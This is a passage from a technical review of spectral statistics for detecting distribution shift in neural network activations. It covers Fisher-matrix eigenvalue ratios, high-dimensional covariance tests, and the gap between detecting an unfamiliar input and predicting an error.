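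Their measure is also sensitive to sample size. In the earlier example of 400 noise vectors with 100 dimensions, the eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Compared with a very large reference set from the same distribution, the smallest eigenvalue appears to have fallen by about 75% and the largest to have risen by about 125%. This effect would largely cancel out if the batches were the same size.

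Janiak and colleagues found larger eigenvalue shifts on unfamiliar images in networks trained on small datasets than in those trained on large ones. This is plausible, but the measure would miss any shift that was mainly a rotation.

### The ratio of two covariance matrices

Comparing the variances direction by direction avoids the rotation problem. Let S₁ be the covariance matrix of the new batch and S₂ that of the reference set. The eigenvalues of S₂⁻¹S₁, which statisticians call a Fisher matrix, are ratios of new variance to reference variance. If the true covariances are the same, the true ratios are all 1. In the rotated example they are 4 and 0.25, because the variance went from 1 to 4 along the falling diagonal and from 4 to 1 along the rising diagonal.

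In finite samples, the ratios vary even when nothing has changed. The Wachter law describes their distribution in the same way that the MP law describes the eigenvalues of a single covariance matrix. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, state it in terms of c, the number of dimensions divided by the number of new vectors, and y, the number of dimensions divided by the number of reference vectors. The edges of the bulk are

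[(1 ± √(c + y − cy))/(1 − y)]²

If c is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the ratios are exactly zero. As the reference set grows, y approaches zero and the edges converge to those of the MP law, (1 ± √c)².

There is also a detection threshold like the BBP transition. Wang and Yao proved that a direction whose true ratio is a, with a above 1, produces a sample eigenvalue outside the bulk only if

a > (1 + √(c + y − cy))/(1 − y)

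Above the threshold, the sample eigenvalue approaches a(a − 1 + c)/((1 − y)a − 1). The table shows the results of these formulas for activations of two sizes.

| Dimensions | Reference vectors | New vectors | Range of nonzero ratios if nothing changed | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 0.20 to 4.91 | 2.22 times |
| 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 0.25 to 2.32 | 1.52 times |
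| 4,096 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.33 to 20.6 | 4.54 times |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.07 to 9.74 | 3.12 times |

In the first row, a direction whose variance has tripled produces an eigenvalue near 5.4, just outside the bulk, but one whose variance has doubled produces no eigenvalue outside it. With 10,000 reference vectors, the doubled variance produces a detectable eigenvalue near 2.55. Decreases in variance are harder to detect. When there are fewer new vectors than dimensions, as in the last two rows, even a direction that has lost nearly all its variance produces no eigenvalue below the bulk.

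The Wachter law suits activations much better than the MP law because the reference covariance can have any shape. Any structure the two batches share cancels in the ratio, so massive activations and gradually declining spectra, which undermine the one-sample noise baseline, matter much less. The rows must still be independent, so each should come from a different prompt, not from neighbouring tokens.

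As with the MP law, a change in only a few directions does not alter the limiting bulk, so Wang and Yao look for evidence of it in the largest and smallest ratios instead of the whole histogram.

The method also needs more reference vectors than dimensions, because otherwise S₂ has no inverse. Shrinkage makes S₂ invertible, but then the Wachter law no longer applies. A practical alternative is a permutation test, in which the researcher pools the two batches, randomly divides the pool into groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the largest ratio. Repeating this many times shows how large the ratio gets by chance.

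### Testing whether two covariance matrices are equal

The classical test of equal covariances fails when there are more dimensions than samples, for the same reason that the likelihood-ratio test of sphericity does. *Covariance matrix testing in high dimension using random projections* (2020) describes a common alternative, estimating the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, tr(Σ₁ − Σ₂)². In the rotated example, the two off-diagonal entries each change by 3, so the sum is 9 + 9 = 18.

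Applying that formula directly to the sample matrices greatly overestimates the difference. For two samples of 400 vectors each, with 100 dimensions and variance 1 in every direction, the expected result is about 50, although the true difference is zero. Tripling the variance of one direction in one sample would add only about 4. *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) introduced a test for this setting whose estimator removes the overestimate by averaging over distinct vectors, much like the corrected participation ratio. The remaining chance variation has a standard deviation of about 1 in this example, so the tripled variance would be easy to detect.

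*A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions* (Lam, Dörnemann and Dette, 2025) combines that estimator with the difference between the two largest eigenvalues. The estimator is good at detecting many small changes, and the eigenvalue difference is good at detecting one large change. An earlier test compared only eigenvalues and sums of their powers, so it would have missed the rotation.

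Lam and colleagues proved that their two statistics are independent in large samples if the covariances are equal and the leading eigenvalues are large enough to separate from the bulk. The two p-values can then be combined as −2 ln p₁ − 2 ln p₂, and the test rejects equality at the 5% level when the result exceeds 9.49. With p-values of 0.08 and 0.07, the result is 10.4, so the combined test detects a change that neither statistic would have detected alone.

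These covariance tests cannot detect a change in the mean, because centring removes it. Lee and colleagues found that a mean shift carried most of the information about hallucinations in their data, so a monitor should also compare the means.

The average squared Mahalanobis distance of a new batch equals the sum of the variance ratios plus a term for the change in mean, so it can detect some changes in either. In the rotated example it rises from 2 to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. But increases and decreases in variance can cancel. Ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2, the same as if neither variance had changed, so the individual ratios are still worth checking.

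### Detecting a shift and predicting an error

An image classifier always mislabels an image from a new category, because it can only choose among the categories it was trained on. A detector of new categories therefore also detects errors. A language model has no fixed list of answers and can be right about an unfamiliar subject, so detecting that a subject is unfamiliar does not establish that the answer is wrong.

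Suppose a model answers 80% of web questions and 75% of legal questions correctly, and half of the questions are legal. A detector that identifies every legal question would have an AUROC of 1.0 for shift but only 0.54 for errors. If accuracy on legal questions fell to 40%, the AUROC for errors would be only 0.71. If the prompts included the relevant law and the model did better on legal questions than on web questions, the AUROC for errors would be below 0.5.

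Changes in image quality cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so a good detector should not flag an image just because it is blurry. When they counted blurred, restyled and resampled images as familiar, every method they tested performed much worse.

Most of the studies here measured only which dataset an input came from:

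| Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | whether an image came from a new category |
| Janiak and colleagues | whether an image came from outside ImageNet |
| *EigenScore* | whether an image came from another dataset |
| Ettori and colleagues | whether a question came from Eurlex |
| Chou and colleagues | accuracy on new categories and on corrupted images |

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on many image classifiers, trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 with varied designs and training settings. All scored between 88% and 95% on test images from those categories. Chou and colleagues then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its activations for categories it had never seen, and measured accuracy. Accuracy was higher for networks whose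 activations within each original category had a higher participation ratio. This is probably because networks with very compressed activations have specialised too narrowly in the original categories.

Chou and colleagues also tested the idea on published ImageNet networks that come with two sets of weights. Two related measures of geometry, which give more influence to the examples that matter most for separating categories, picked the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The paper reports 37% for choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to include networks for which the measures did not clearly favor either set. On the same 126 comparisons, the rate from their results is about 32%, so the advantage of geometry is slightly larger.

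However, the advantage depends on the type of network. Geometry was right in 58 of 72 comparisons (81%) for the eight RegNet networks, but in only 12 of 27 (44%) for the three vision transformers. This is a reason for caution in extending the result to language models, which are also transformers.

The result does not extend to familiar categories in corrupted images, such as noisy or pixelated ones, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although not a reliable one. The geometric measures also describe a network before any shift occurs, so they can help someone choose between networks but not detect a problem in a particular batch.

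Other researchers estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled batch from the model's predictions, as in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025). Dispersity means how evenly the predictions are spread across categories. One measure of both confidence and dispersity is the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which has one row per input. For two inputs and two categories, the sum is 2 if the model confidently chooses a different category for each input, 1.41 if it confidently chooses the same one for both, and 1 if it gives every category a probability of 0.5. This measure is also spectral but needs only the model's outputs, so an activation-based predictor of accuracy should have to outperform it.
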